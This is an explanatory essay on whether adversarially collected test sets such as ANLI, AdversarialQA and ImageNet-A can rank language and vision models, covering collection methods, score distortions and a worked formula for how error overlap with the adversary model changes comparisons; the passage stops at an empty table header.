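# Whether Adversarially Collected Benchmarks Can Compare Models

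## How adversarial test sets are built

An adversarially collected test set is made up of questions that people can answer but a chosen AI model, the *adversary model*, gets wrong. Researchers then use these questions to test other models. The practice spread from about 2018 in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, as researchers' existing tests stopped being hard. Many of these researchers agree that a score on such a set is a poor measure of how good a model is in absolute terms, but they disagree about whether the set can still show which of two models is better.

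### Benchmarks, tasks and scores

A benchmark is a dataset and a scoring rule that researchers share to compare models on equal terms. GLUE, for instance, combines nine English-language tasks and averages a model's scores on them. Developers usually train a model on one part of the dataset and score it on another, the test set, whose questions the model has not seen. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of test questions the model answers correctly.

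Two tasks recur in work on adversarial collection. In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads a passage and a statement and decides whether the passage entails the statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. In an example from *SuperGLUE* (2019), by Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, the passage reports that the widow of the actor Christopher Reeve has died of lung cancer, and the statement is that Reeve had an accident. The passage leaves this open. In question answering by text span, the model marks the part of a passage that answers a question. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues collected more than 100,000 such questions on Wikipedia articles for *SQuAD* (2016). One question is what causes precipitation to fall, and the answer is the word "gravity" in the passage.

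A span can be nearly right, so Rajpurkar and colleagues used two scores. Exact match (EM) is the share of answers identical to a reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's words that occur in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that the model supplied). Suppose the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model answers "monsoon trough". The exact match score is 0. Both scores ignore articles, so the reference counts as four words. The model supplied two of them and no other words, so precision is 1, recall is 0.5, and F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67.

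### Why ordinary benchmarks stopped separating models

Models took around 15 years to come near human performance on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and about seven to pass it on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, according to Nie, Williams and colleagues in *Adversarial NLI* (2019). They reached human performance faster on language benchmarks. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) says the best F1 score passed the human figure after 25 months on the first version of SQuAD and after ten months on its harder successor, SQuAD 2.0. The average score on GLUE rose from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 in May 2019, when Nangia and Bowman, in *Human vs. Muppet* (2019), measured 87.1 for non-experts with a few minutes' instruction. By early July the best system scored 88.4, and Wang and colleagues were already introducing a replacement.

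A saturated benchmark is poor at comparing models even if they still differ, because questions that every model answers correctly cannot tell them apart. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) note that improving accuracy from 98% to 98.1% removes the same twentieth of the remaining errors as improving it from 80% to 81%, but detecting the smaller gain reliably takes about a hundred times as many test examples. Saturation remains a problem. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the uncertainty in their scores, and found high or very high saturation on 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks.

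High scores could also be misleading. Crowdworkers who write NLI statements leave traces of the label in their wording (contradictions may contain more negations, for example), and a model can learn these traces instead of the task. Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on the statements without the passages. It still scored about 72% on SNLI, a standard NLI benchmark where guessing scores about 33%.

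Keeping only the questions that a current model gets wrong seemed likely to address both complaints. The questions would be hard by construction, and the filter would remove any question containing a cue that let the model answer correctly.

### Writers against a model: Adversarial NLI

Model-in-the-loop collection puts a person in front of a running model and asks for examples that defeat it. The best-known case is Adversarial NLI (ANLI), the dataset that Nie and colleagues built with workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The loop has five steps:

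1. A writer receives a passage and a target label: the statement should be definitely correct given the passage, definitely incorrect, or neither.
2. The writer composes a statement to fit the label.
3. The adversary model classifies the pair, and the writer sees the probability it gives to each label.
4. If the model picks the target label, the writer tries again, up to 5 times in the first round of collection and 10 times in later ones. If the model picks another label, the writer notes why it may have gone wrong, and the turn ends.
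5. Two other people judge the pair. If both agree with the writer, the example stands; if only one does, a third person breaks the tie.

An example can enter the test set only if it fooled the model and at least two checkers confirmed its label. The training set also includes attempts that the model classified correctly, which nobody checks, and examples on which two checkers overruled the writer's label.

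The check removes many apparent model errors. In the first round, the adversary model disagreed with the writer on 29.7% of attempts, but checkers confirmed the writer's label in only 18.3% of all attempts. This second figure is the *verified error rate*. In the second round, the check removed about half of the apparent errors, reducing the rate from 16.6% to 8.1%. A mislabelled statement "fools" any model that classifies it correctly, so without the check the test set would contain many of the writers' own mistakes.

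Nie and colleagues ran the loop three times, each time with new passages and a stronger adversary model. In this method, called *dynamic adversarial data collection*, researchers retrain the adversary model after each round on what the writers have just produced.

| Round | Adversary model | Training data of the adversary model | Passages | Verified error rate | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
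| 1 | BERT-Large | SNLI, MNLI | Wikipedia | 18.3% | 1,000 |
| 2 | RoBERTa ensemble | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, round 1 | Wikipedia | 8.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 | RoBERTa ensemble | as in round 2, plus round 2 data | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech transcripts, how-to articles | 8.6% | 1,200 |

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018, and RoBERTa is a more thoroughly trained model of the same design. MNLI, like SNLI, is an older NLI dataset whose examples people wrote without testing them against a model. FEVER is a fact-checking dataset that Nie and colleagues recast as NLI. The rate rose slightly in the third round because of the new kinds of passage; on Wikipedia passages alone, it fell to 6.9%.

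The "ensemble" in ANLI is a set of RoBERTa copies trained from different random starting points. ANLI drew one copy at random each time, so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy, whereas the models in an ensemble usually vote. An example in the second or third test set has therefore fooled one copy, and another may well get it right.

An example from the second round shows how the loop works. The passage defines a melee weapon as any weapon used in hand-to-hand fighting, unlike ranged weapons, which act at a distance. The target label was contradiction, and the writer wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model predicted entailment, perhaps because so many of the statement's words occur in the passage. One checker chose contradiction and another chose neutral, which is defensible because the definition does not quite say what such weapons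 are *good* for. The third chose contradiction, so the example went into the development set with two votes out of three. The test set follows the same rule.

A label can become wrong over time even if two checkers confirmed it. Another second-round passage describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 remake of a 1978 film, and the statement gives the film's age as both 41 and 15 years. Two checkers confirmed that the passage entails this, but it was true only in 2019. Such cases seem to be rare. In an expert reading of 500 development examples from each round, 3 to 4% were ambiguous or had a debatable label.

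Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) later turned the scheme into a public web platform, *Dynabench*, which started with NLI, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection.

### One protocol, three adversaries: AdversarialQA

*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) applied the loop to span questions and produced the dataset now called AdversarialQA. It kept SQuAD's annotation protocol and Wikipedia passages. A writer asks a question and highlights the answer, the model answers too, and the software computes the F1 between the two answers. If F1 is above 40%, the model wins and the writer has to think of a harder question. For example, if the writer marked "New York" and the model answered "New York City", F1 is 80% and the model wins. A question stays in the test set only if at least one of three other people gives a matching answer. Between 12% and 17% of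 the questions failed that check, depending on the adversary model.

This dataset is useful for comparing models because Bartolo and colleagues ran the whole procedure three times, changing little except the adversary model. The first adversary was BiDAF, a recurrent network from before BERT; the second was BERT-Large and the third RoBERTa-Large. All three were trained on SQuAD, and each run produced 1,000 test questions. The three test sets therefore have the same size and the same kind of material, and differ mainly in which model's errors they contain.

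The datasets are not matched in every respect. Writers beat BiDAF 59% of the time but RoBERTa only 44%, and the questions RoBERTa got wrong were also harder for people. Bartolo and colleagues note that SQuAD is the limiting case of their procedure, in which the model in the loop always answers wrongly and every question is accepted.

### Filtering a pool without writers

Adversarial filtering starts from an existing pool of candidate examples instead of having a writer respond to the model. It trains a model on part of the pool, runs it on the rest, and removes or replaces the examples that are easy for the model. Then it splits the pool differently and repeats.

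*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method for multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. A question might describe a woman on stage taking a seat at the piano, and offer four endings. The right one, in which she "nervously sets her fingers on the keys", comes from the real caption. Zellers and colleagues used a language model to generate 1,023 candidate wrong endings per caption. On each pass, they trained a group of simple classifiers on 80% of the data to distinguish real endings from machine-written ones by style alone (length, word choice and common word sequences). In the other 20%, they kept the captions and real endings but replaced wrong endings that the classifiers easily identified with ones that were harder for them to identify. The classifiers' accuracy fell from around 60% to near chance, and crowdworkers then removed gibberish and wrong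 endings that were too plausible.

People scored 88% on SWAG. The best models at first scored below 60%, but BERT soon reached 86%. In the follow-up paper, *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found that BERT still scored 74.8% when shown only the endings. The machine-written endings had a recognisable style that the simple classifiers had missed. They therefore built HellaSwag with stronger models, using GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT-Large to filter them. People scored 95.6% on the new test. BERT-Large scored 47.3%, the highest of the models tested, even though it had been the filter.

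HellaSwag also kept some cues that let models pick the correct ending without the question, because a filter can remove only the cues that its own model detects. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) removed HellaSwag's question text or replaced it with filler Latin, and about 68% of model predictions stayed the same. Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters chose the correct ending both with and without the question on 60% of items, where guessing alone gets 25% right.

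The difference between filtering and a live loop matters for any later comparison. In filtering, the model's errors come from a pool of examples, the *source distribution*, that exists before the model is run on it, and a researcher can check what the filter removed. In a live loop, the writer learns from every failed attempt, so the adversary model influences which examples people write as well as which ones are kept. Bartolo and colleagues distinguish the two methods on this basis. Bowman and Dahl call both "adversarial filtering" because both produce a dataset of examples that a model fails.

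Suppose model A scores 40% and model B scores 50% on questions that a third model got wrong. A reader may want to know whether model A's *absolute score* of 40% measures its ability at the task. They may also want to know whether the *relative ranking* of the two models would be the same on questions that nobody had selected for the third model's errors. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) treats these as largely separate issues, and a test set could be a poor measure of ability but still be useful for ranking models.

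## Absolute scores and relative rankings

### Why the absolute score does not measure ability

The case against absolute scores starts with Bowman's observation that if a model makes any errors at all, someone can collect them into a test set on which it will score zero. A model that fails one question in ten and a model that fails one in a million would both score zero on sets built from their own errors, so a zero is compatible with any level of ability short of perfection.

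ANLI is a real example. BERT, the adversary model in the first round, scored 0.0% on that round's test set, while Nie and colleagues measured the same model at 91.3% on SNLI and 86.7% on MNLI. The test set excludes the roughly 70% of attempts in which writers failed to fool BERT.

Bowman's next premise is that a model similar enough to the adversary will also score very low, however able it is, because it makes many of the same mistakes. The second and third rounds of ANLI each used several copies of RoBERTa as adversaries, and these models scored 19.3% and 20.4% on their own rounds. Random guessing would score about 33%, since the three labels are equally common. The models scored so far below guessing because the writers kept only questions that the model or a near-identical one had answered wrongly. Lack of skill alone would not produce scores that low.

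The last premise is that even a careful and well-qualified reader would score zero on a set of items collected because that reader got them wrong. Such items exist because much of the disagreement between annotators in language-understanding datasets reflects judgement, not carelessness, so a careful reader will sometimes differ from the majority label and be marked wrong. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, discuss an MNLI example whose passage says that you could annex Cuba but "they wouldn't like that a bit". Annotators had to judge it against the statement that annexing Cuba is a great idea. Of 100 people, 69 called this a contradiction and 31 thought the passage left it open.

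Asking more people to check the labels does not help the reader in the minority. Under ANLI's two-out-of-three rule, checkers picked at random from those 100 people would confirm "contradiction" about 77% of the time, and the question would enter the test set as verified. Such questions are not rare. Bowman and Dahl cite a finding that 20% of examples across several entailment datasets are significantly ambiguous. In a collection used by Madaan and colleagues, where 100 people had labelled each example, replacing the original label with the majority's changed 32% of the labels for MNLI and 25% for SNLI. Those examples seem to be harder than the average in either dataset, so the figures probably overstate the problem for the datasets as a whole.

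Selecting on errors may make this worse as models improve. Madaan and colleagues read 40 MNLI predictions that counted as errors for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model Meta released in 2024, and found some ambiguity in every one. Filtering MNLI for that model's errors would therefore produce a test set made up largely of questions on which people disagree.

Bowman concludes that absolute scores on adversarially collected sets are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". This is persuasive for low scores. But a high score is some evidence of skill, because a model that answers 95% of ANLI correctly has solved many questions that people verified and that an earlier model failed. Even so, Bowman and Dahl warn that filtering can remove all coverage of skills that a task needs and the adversary has mastered. A newer model that lacked one of those skills would then lose no points for it.

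### Papers that read ANLI as a measure of ability

Bowman looked through papers citing ANLI and found several that left out how its questions were chosen. He gives examples but doesn't estimate how common the mistake is. Talmor and colleagues (2020) cited ANLI as evidence that language models ignore negation. Hidey and colleagues (2020) cited it for the claim that numerical reasoning and inferences from word meaning are difficult. Liu and colleagues (2020) used the adversary models' own scores to support a warning that models like BERT may fail catastrophically "in adversarial scenarios". Bowman calls this warning trivial but easy to misread.

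The claim about numerical reasoning comes from misreading the ANLI paper's figures on kinds of reasoning. In the expert reading of development examples, numbers and quantities played a part in 38% of those from the first round and 32% of those from the second. These percentages are shares of the model's errors, so they don't measure how often the model fails when a question involves numbers. Suppose writers make 1,000 attempts that involve numbers and 1,000 that do not, and the model gets 100 of the first group wrong and 150 of the second. Questions with numbers would then make up 40% of the test set even though the model gets them wrong less often. Working out which kind is harder also requires the attempts that did not fool the model, which the test set leaves out.

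Another of Bowman's examples is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in which Bender and colleagues cite results on filtered data to argue that systems built on language models do no actual language understanding. They describe the filtering as a careful removal of spurious cues. The filtering algorithm, AFLite, uses an ensemble of deliberately weak models. Because these are weaker than the models being tested, the filtering doesn't force any tested model to score zero. Bowman objects that AFLite can still distort absolute scores by any amount, for reasons unrelated to the skill the dataset is meant to test.

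Bowman considers these cases of *underclaiming*, the habit of describing AI systems as less capable than they are. He thinks it damages researchers' credibility and leaves society less prepared for systems that work well. He proposes that anyone reporting a failure state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick that model or one like it.

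### Why the ranking is a separate question

None of this settles whether one model is better than another, a question Bowman sets aside in a footnote as "largely orthogonal." Models can all score low on a hard benchmark and still be ranked correctly, as students can on a hard exam.

In a later workshop talk, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman called adversarial collection "unfixably broken" as a way of making benchmark test sets, and said that the results can measure neither absolute nor relative performance. He argued that the rankings contain *ranking artifacts*, predictable patterns that do not come from differences in ability. The adversary ranks last because it scores zero by design, and models that resemble it rank near the bottom. He illustrated this with ANLI's own results and with experiments by Phang and colleagues (2021).

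Bowman and Dahl had already pointed out that a new model can beat the adversary either by making fewer errors or by making different ones, because the test set lacks the questions that would expose the different errors. They described how a developer could exploit this deliberately, for instance by avoiding all the text on which the adversary was trained, so that the two models' mistakes overlap less and the new model climbs the leaderboard without being any better at the task.

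Bowman makes one exception in the talk, listing adversarial collection as a promising way to compare the robustness of a known set of models. This is plausibly because researchers with a fixed list of models can have writers attack each one and compare how often the attacks succeed, so no single model's errors determine the questions. A published benchmark has to test future models, but its adversary stays the same.

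### Equal questions, hard questions and shared weaknesses

Rankings are easier to defend than absolute scores because all the models answer the same questions and are marked against the same labels. If the questions are harder than usual, they are harder for every model, and any model can lose a point to a debatable label.

One model's failures decided which questions every model would answer, which weakens this defence. A question enters the set only if the adversary disagreed with its label, so where two readings are defensible, the answer key holds the one the adversary did not choose. Models that resolve ambiguity as the adversary did will therefore lose points. Bowman makes a related point in the talk, citing Wallace and colleagues (2022), that common interfaces for live collection make it easy to tilt subjective calls against the target model by accident. The argument from equal treatment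 still seems sound for comparing two models that are equally unlike the adversary.

Difficulty is also an advantage. When models get about half the questions right, a better model has plenty of room to score higher, and Bowman and Dahl themselves say that benchmarks need to be much harder, much larger or both. They estimate that a few thousand questions are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81% under typical conditions. ANLI's test sets are smaller, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of roughly three points either way, which is still precise enough to tell apart models with clearly different scores.

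But a harder dataset only makes a comparison more precise. As Bowman says in the talk, making a dataset harder is not the same as making it more representative of the behaviour it is supposed to test. If the questions favour one model for reasons unrelated to its ability, a larger gap between the scores makes a wrong conclusion look more certain.

Nie and colleagues offer a more interesting defence. They took the below-chance scores of the RoBERTa copies to mean that the writers had found weaknesses of a whole "model class" rather than the quirks of one model. If they are right, the questions test something many models do badly, and a model that answers more of them correctly has made progress on a common problem.

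Their results give good evidence for part of this. BERT, trained only on SNLI and MNLI, scored 28.9% on the second test set and 28.8% on the third. Both scores are worse than guessing, even though the questions in both sets were chosen for RoBERTa's errors, so the two models must share some weaknesses. The copies are weaker evidence because they shared a design and training data.

The same results also show that RoBERTa had weaknesses of its own. When Nie and colleagues trained both models on SNLI and MNLI alone, RoBERTa scored 4.1 points higher than BERT on MNLI, but 3.5 points lower on the second ANLI test set and 6.7 points lower on the third. The next table compares models that they trained on SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and the training data from all three ANLI rounds. One of them, XLNet, is another language model from 2019, with a different design.

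| Model | MNLI | Round 1 (adversary: BERT) | Round 2 (adversary: RoBERTa) | Round 3 (adversary: RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.0% | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% |
| XLNet | 89.6% | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |
| RoBERTa | 91.0% | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

RoBERTa leads BERT by 16.4 points where BERT was the adversary and by less than one point where RoBERTa was. It beats XLNet on MNLI and in the first round but trails it in the other two. Some of these gaps are within the margin of error, and the rounds differ in their passages and in how long the writers kept trying, so the table cannot prove that the choice of adversary caused the changes. Nie and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the three models have "different weaknesses", and that the writers had found examples that RoBERTa generally struggles with. This is a reason for caution in using the second and third rounds to rank RoBERTa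 against the others.

### Rankings that survive new test data

The strongest evidence for trusting rankings comes from benchmarks that were not collected adversarially, mostly in image classification. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and a similar period, had crowdworkers check the labels, and sampled 10,000 images. Existing models lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy, which Recht and colleagues equate to about five years of progress.

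The order of the models hardly changed. A straight line described the relationship well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

A model with 80% on the old test set would get about 68.6% on the new one, and a model with 75% would get about 63.1%. Their order would stay the same, and the gap between them would grow slightly, from 5 points to about 5.5. The actual changes in rank were mostly small and affected models whose scores were already close. The first-place model, with 82.9% on the old test set, dropped to third, and the fourth-place model, with 82.5%, rose to first. Both scored 72.2% on the new images. AlexNet, a much older network, stayed in 64th place.

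Recht and colleagues could also bring accuracies almost back to their original level by using only the easiest images they had gathered. Absolute scores can therefore shift considerably even when nobody is trying to fool a model, while the ranking of models seems to be much more stable.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern more widely. They trained models on one dataset and tested them on held-out examples from it and on a second dataset. They then plotted one accuracy against the other, after rescaling both to spread out values near 0 and 100%. For 219 ImageNet models, a straight line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on the new ImageNet test set. The fit was nearly as good when the second dataset came from another benchmark with the same categories, or from satellite images taken in later years. It was looser for wildlife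 photographs from new camera locations, where the line accounted for 88.1% of the variation.

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, went further and built a dataset similar in size to ImageNet but otherwise very different. Its 1,000 categories, with 1,000 images each, differ from ImageNet's, the images come from a web crawl, and no person checked the labels. They trained nine network designs from scratch on it. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine designs ranked in the same order. Because each network was trained on the new data, this compares methods of building a model, whereas Recht and colleagues compared finished models. Salaudeen and Hardt caution against extending their result to scores interpreted as measures of capability.

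*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a study of what benchmark results can justify, reports that ImageNet rankings are also largely consistent across different scoring rules. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt concludes that rankings are the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks and that the scores do not carry over.

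A model's accuracy on familiar data is sometimes a poor guide to its accuracy on new data. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on tumour images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on images from a new hospital. *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) compared 500 network designs and found that their ImageNet order held on many other datasets, but on three others some of the best ImageNet designs did extremely badly. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can cause models with higher accuracy on familiar data to do worse on new data.

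Using this work to defend adversarial test sets has a more basic problem. The studies changed where the images came from, how people labelled them or what they depicted, but did not pick images because a particular model had misclassified them. Recht and colleagues state that their new test set is independent of the existing classifiers by construction, and adversarial collection breaks that independence. Their result shows that rankings can hold under a change in difficulty that affects all models alike. When images are selected for one model's errors, whether the ranking holds depends on how much each model's errors overlap with that model's. Stable rankings under ordinary changes of data do not settle that question.

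*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models on a range of datasets, including the adversarially collected ImageNet-A. ImageNet-A contains labelled images from Flickr and other sites that ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, got wrong. Taori and colleagues found the familiar straight line on ordinary new datasets, but on ImageNet-A the line had a sharp bend, which they call a "knee", at ResNet-50's level of accuracy.

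Models less accurate on ImageNet than ResNet-50, which was used to filter ImageNet-A, scored close to chance on ImageNet-A (0.5%, because it has 200 categories). For models more accurate than ResNet-50, each additional point on ImageNet brought at least eight points on ImageNet-A. The better models still broadly came out ahead, which supports using the benchmark to rank models. But ImageNet-A barely separated the weaker models, which ordinary test sets separated easily, and it greatly exaggerated the differences between the stronger ones. Someone who saw only the ImageNet-A scores might conclude that image classifiers had improved suddenly just after ResNet-50.

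Taori and colleagues compare this with BERT's rapid success on SWAG and take both cases as evidence that adversarial filtering can produce tests that are hard only for models that existed at the time.

### ANLI and large language models

Current models are very different from BERT and RoBERTa, the adversaries used to collect ANLI, which might make ANLI fairer for comparing them. If two new models are both very different from those adversaries, there is no obvious reason for one to share more of the adversaries' mistakes than the other.

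Madaan and colleagues tested whether NLI benchmarks can still distinguish between language models. They used three sizes of Llama 3.1, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and three models from Mistral. All six were base models, meaning that their developers had not yet trained them to follow instructions. Each prompt included a few solved examples, and the model chose from the possible answers. Without examples, the models did badly on most of the benchmarks, but adding more than about ten brought little further improvement.

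On the development set from ANLI's third round, the larger models clearly beat the smaller ones in both families, and the three Llama models ranked in order of size. None scored above 70%, whereas the best models reached 80 to 90% on some of the other benchmarks. Madaan and colleagues also trained two Llama-style models from scratch and tested them during training. The 70-billion-parameter model began to improve on ANLI after about 250 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and after about 500 billion it outscored a BERT model trained for the task. The researchers found little sign that test questions in the training data had raised the models' scores, although their check was inconclusive for ANLI because almost every example shared some wording with the training text.

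ANLI could still separate large language models in 2024, but the comparison was an easy one. A model with 405 billion parameters should beat one with 8 billion from the same family, and MNLI and SNLI, which were not collected adversarially, also showed a clear gap between small and large models. Correctly ordering two models of similar strength from different companies would be stronger evidence. Much stronger models have also appeared since then, and may have reduced the room left for improvement on ANLI.

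Building a benchmark adversarially does not guarantee that it stays hard, either. In αNLI, one of the other tests, a model chooses which of two explanations better fits a pair of events, and its makers used adversarial filtering to select difficult pairs of explanations. αNLI was the only one of the five tests that did not separate the two largest Llama models, which both scored around 85% on it.

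Rankings of large language models are generally less stable than those of image classifiers. Zhang (2026) reports an average agreement of 0.52 between the rankings of 61 language models on 24 benchmarks. The figure is Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Ignoring ties, 0.52 means that two benchmarks rank roughly one pair of models in four in opposite orders. An unexpected ranking on ANLI could therefore have causes unrelated to its adversary.

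One likely cause is unequal preparation, since developers train language models on different text and a weaker model may have seen more material that resembles the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave every model the same training on a benchmark's task before testing it, and agreement between the rankings rose on all 24 benchmarks. Researchers could do the same with ANLI, which comes with more than 160,000 training examples. That would reduce differences in preparation, but it would not remove the effect of how the test questions were selected. Nie and colleagues gave BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa the same task training, and the models' order still differed between the round built against BERT and the rounds built against RoBERTa.

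## How selecting one model's errors changes a comparison

When a test set keeps only the questions from a fixed pool that the adversary model got wrong, another model's score depends on its accuracy on the full pool and on how much its correct answers overlap with the adversary's. The less accurate of two models can score higher on the test set if its overlap is sufficiently smaller.

### What the test set measures

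Take a source distribution in which every question has a correct label. Let a be the adversary's accuracy on it, m the accuracy of some other model, and c the share of questions that both models answer correctly. The adversary misses a share 1 − a of the pool, and those questions make up the test set. The other model answers a share m of the pool correctly, but the part it has in common with the adversary, c, never reaches the test set. That leaves m − c, so the model's score on the adversarial set is

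s = (m − c) / (1 − a)

For the adversary itself, m and c both equal a, and the score is zero at any level of ability.

Two models that take the same test have the same denominator. Model 1 therefore ranks above model 2 only if m₁ − c₁ is larger than m₂ − c₂, which rearranges to

m₁ − m₂ > c₁ − c₂

On a large random sample from the pool, model 1 would outscore the other model if it were more accurate. On the questions the adversary got wrong, it scores higher only if its lead in accuracy on the pool exceeds its lead in correct answers shared with the adversary. If model 1 improves by answering ten more questions correctly, but the adversary also answered those ten correctly, its score does not change because the benchmark excludes them.

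Suppose the pool has 1,000 questions and the adversary answers 800 of them correctly, so a = 0.80. Model 1 has m = 0.84 and c = 0.76, and model 2 has m = 0.78 and c = 0.66.

| Correct answers | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| In the whole pool of 1,000 | 840 (84%) | 780 (78%) |
| Among the 800 questions the adversary got right | 760 (95%) | 660 (82.5%) |
| Among the 200 questions the adversary got wrong | 80 (40%) | 120 (60%) |

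Only the bottom row reaches the leaderboard, where the worse model leads by 20 points. Its advantage there is real, but it covers a fifth of the pool, and model 1 is 12.5 points better on the other four fifths. A model's accuracy is a weighted average of the two lower rows, and an adversarial test set reports one of them and discards the other. (A researcher who had kept a sample of the discarded questions could estimate both.)

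Bowman's premise is that a model similar enough to the adversary will score poorly, whatever its ability. This is the case where c is close to m. The example shows that the resemblance does not have to be extreme to reverse a ranking. Model 1 is four points more accurate than the adversary and corrects 80 of the adversary's 200 errors, but it scores lower on those errors than a model that is less accurate than the adversary.

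Selecting one model's errors can distort a comparison less when the models being compared are more accurate. A model that makes few errors cannot fail many test questions, even if the adversary also gets every one of those questions wrong. With a = 0.80, a model with 84% accuracy could score as low as 20% on the adversarial set, one with 95% accuracy no lower than 75%, and one with 99% accuracy no lower than 95%. An inferior model could therefore beat the 84% model by up to 80 points but the 99% model by at most five. In this sense, adversarial sets are safest for ranking models that are far more accurate than the adversary, though by then the scores are all close to the maximum and the test is nearly saturated.

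### How much overlap to expect

Models that have nothing in common still agree on many questions, simply because both are often right. If their errors are independent, c equals a × m, and the formula reduces to s = m. The adversarial set would then give every such model the same score as an ordinary test, and questions that were hard for the adversary would be no harder for anyone else. Any drop below the ordinary score comes from overlap beyond what independence predicts:

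s = m − (c − a × m) / (1 − a)

In the example, if their errors were independent, model 1 and the adversary would both be right on 67.2% of the pool. They are both right on 76%, an excess of 8.8 points. Dividing that excess by 0.2, the share of the pool the adversary gets wrong, gives a penalty of 44 points, which lowers model 1's accuracy from 84% on the pool to 40% on the selected items. For model 2, the excess is 3.6 points and the penalty is 18, which lowers its accuracy from 78% to 60%.

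As an extreme case, suppose two models each answer 80% of the original questions correctly. One is an exact copy of the adversary, and the other makes errors independently of it. On the questions the adversary got wrong, the copy would score 0% and the other model 80%, even though they are equally accurate overall.

Researchers who compare vision models with people call this kind of overlap *error consistency*, a measure discussed in *Beyond accuracy* (2020). They take the share of items that two observers both get right or both get wrong, subtract the share expected if their errors were independent, and divide by the largest possible excess. The result, Cohen's kappa, is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when the two observers fail on the same items. The subtraction matters because two observers who are each 95% accurate agree on 90.5% of items even when their errors are independent, as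 *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out. In the worked example, kappa with the adversary is about 0.59 for model 1 and 0.22 for model 2.

Kappa could help a benchmark's users judge which models the selection penalizes most. But *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows that a difference in accuracy between two classifiers limits how high their kappa can be. If one is perfect, kappa is 0 whatever the other's accuracy. A low value can therefore mean that two models make different mistakes, or only that one makes many more than the other. Computing kappa also requires both models' answers on the unselected pool, which users of a published adversarial test set usually do not have.

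### What wrong labels and human writers change

The formula holds for a fixed pool with correct labels. Wrong labels do more harm in an adversarial set than in an ordinary one, because selection concentrates them. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 questions have wrong labels and the adversary gives the true answer to all 20. Those answers count among its 200 errors, so the share of wrong labels rises from 2% in the pool to 10% in the test set. Checkers catch many wrong labels, but they miss those where they make the same mistake as the writer.

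Human writers depart further from simple selection because they change the pool of questions itself. In AdversarialQA, writers read on screen that the AI was "quite smart" and that they should avoid words from the passage. The longest run of words that a question shared with its passage averaged 3.0 words in SQuAD, 2.2 in the questions that beat BiDAF and 2.0 in those that beat RoBERTa. Some of that drop comes from selection and some from writers learning what works. In ANLI, writers made an average of 3.4 attempts per passage in the first round and 6.4 in the second, so they had more chances to find the second adversary's weaknesses.

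One can still apply the formula by treating all the attempts as the pool from which the successful ones are kept. But m is then a model's accuracy on questions that people aimed at the adversary, so a model that resembles the adversary will probably have a lower m, as well as a higher c relative to m. The formula therefore probably understates the penalty on human-written sets. Adding back the failed attempts would not restore a neutral test, because people aimed those at the adversary too.

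### BERT and RoBERTa on each other's errors

The published ANLI results contain a reversal of the kind the formula predicts. When Nie and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on only SNLI and MNLI, RoBERTa scored higher than BERT on both datasets but lower in the two rounds collected against RoBERTa. RoBERTa also scored higher in the first round, but that round was collected against this same BERT model, which scored zero on it by design.

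The RoBERTa in this comparison differs from the second- and third-round adversaries, which had trained on additional data, so the penalty seems to extend to a closely related model. The second-round gap of 3.5 points could be chance, because with 1,000 questions the margin of error on the difference is about four points if the two scores are treated as separate samples. The third-round gap of 6.7 points is nearly twice its margin of error.

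Both models also scored below chance in those two rounds. Random guesses don't depend on the adversary's errors, so a random guesser scores the same on an adversarial set as on any other set with balanced labels. It would have outscored both models in those rounds, while trailing them by more than 50 points on MNLI. This makes it hard to interpret BERT's lead over RoBERTa as greater skill.

Nie and colleagues also report results as they added training data. The next table shows these results for both models, and an asterisk marks each row that describes the adversary for that round.

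| Model and training data | MNLI | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
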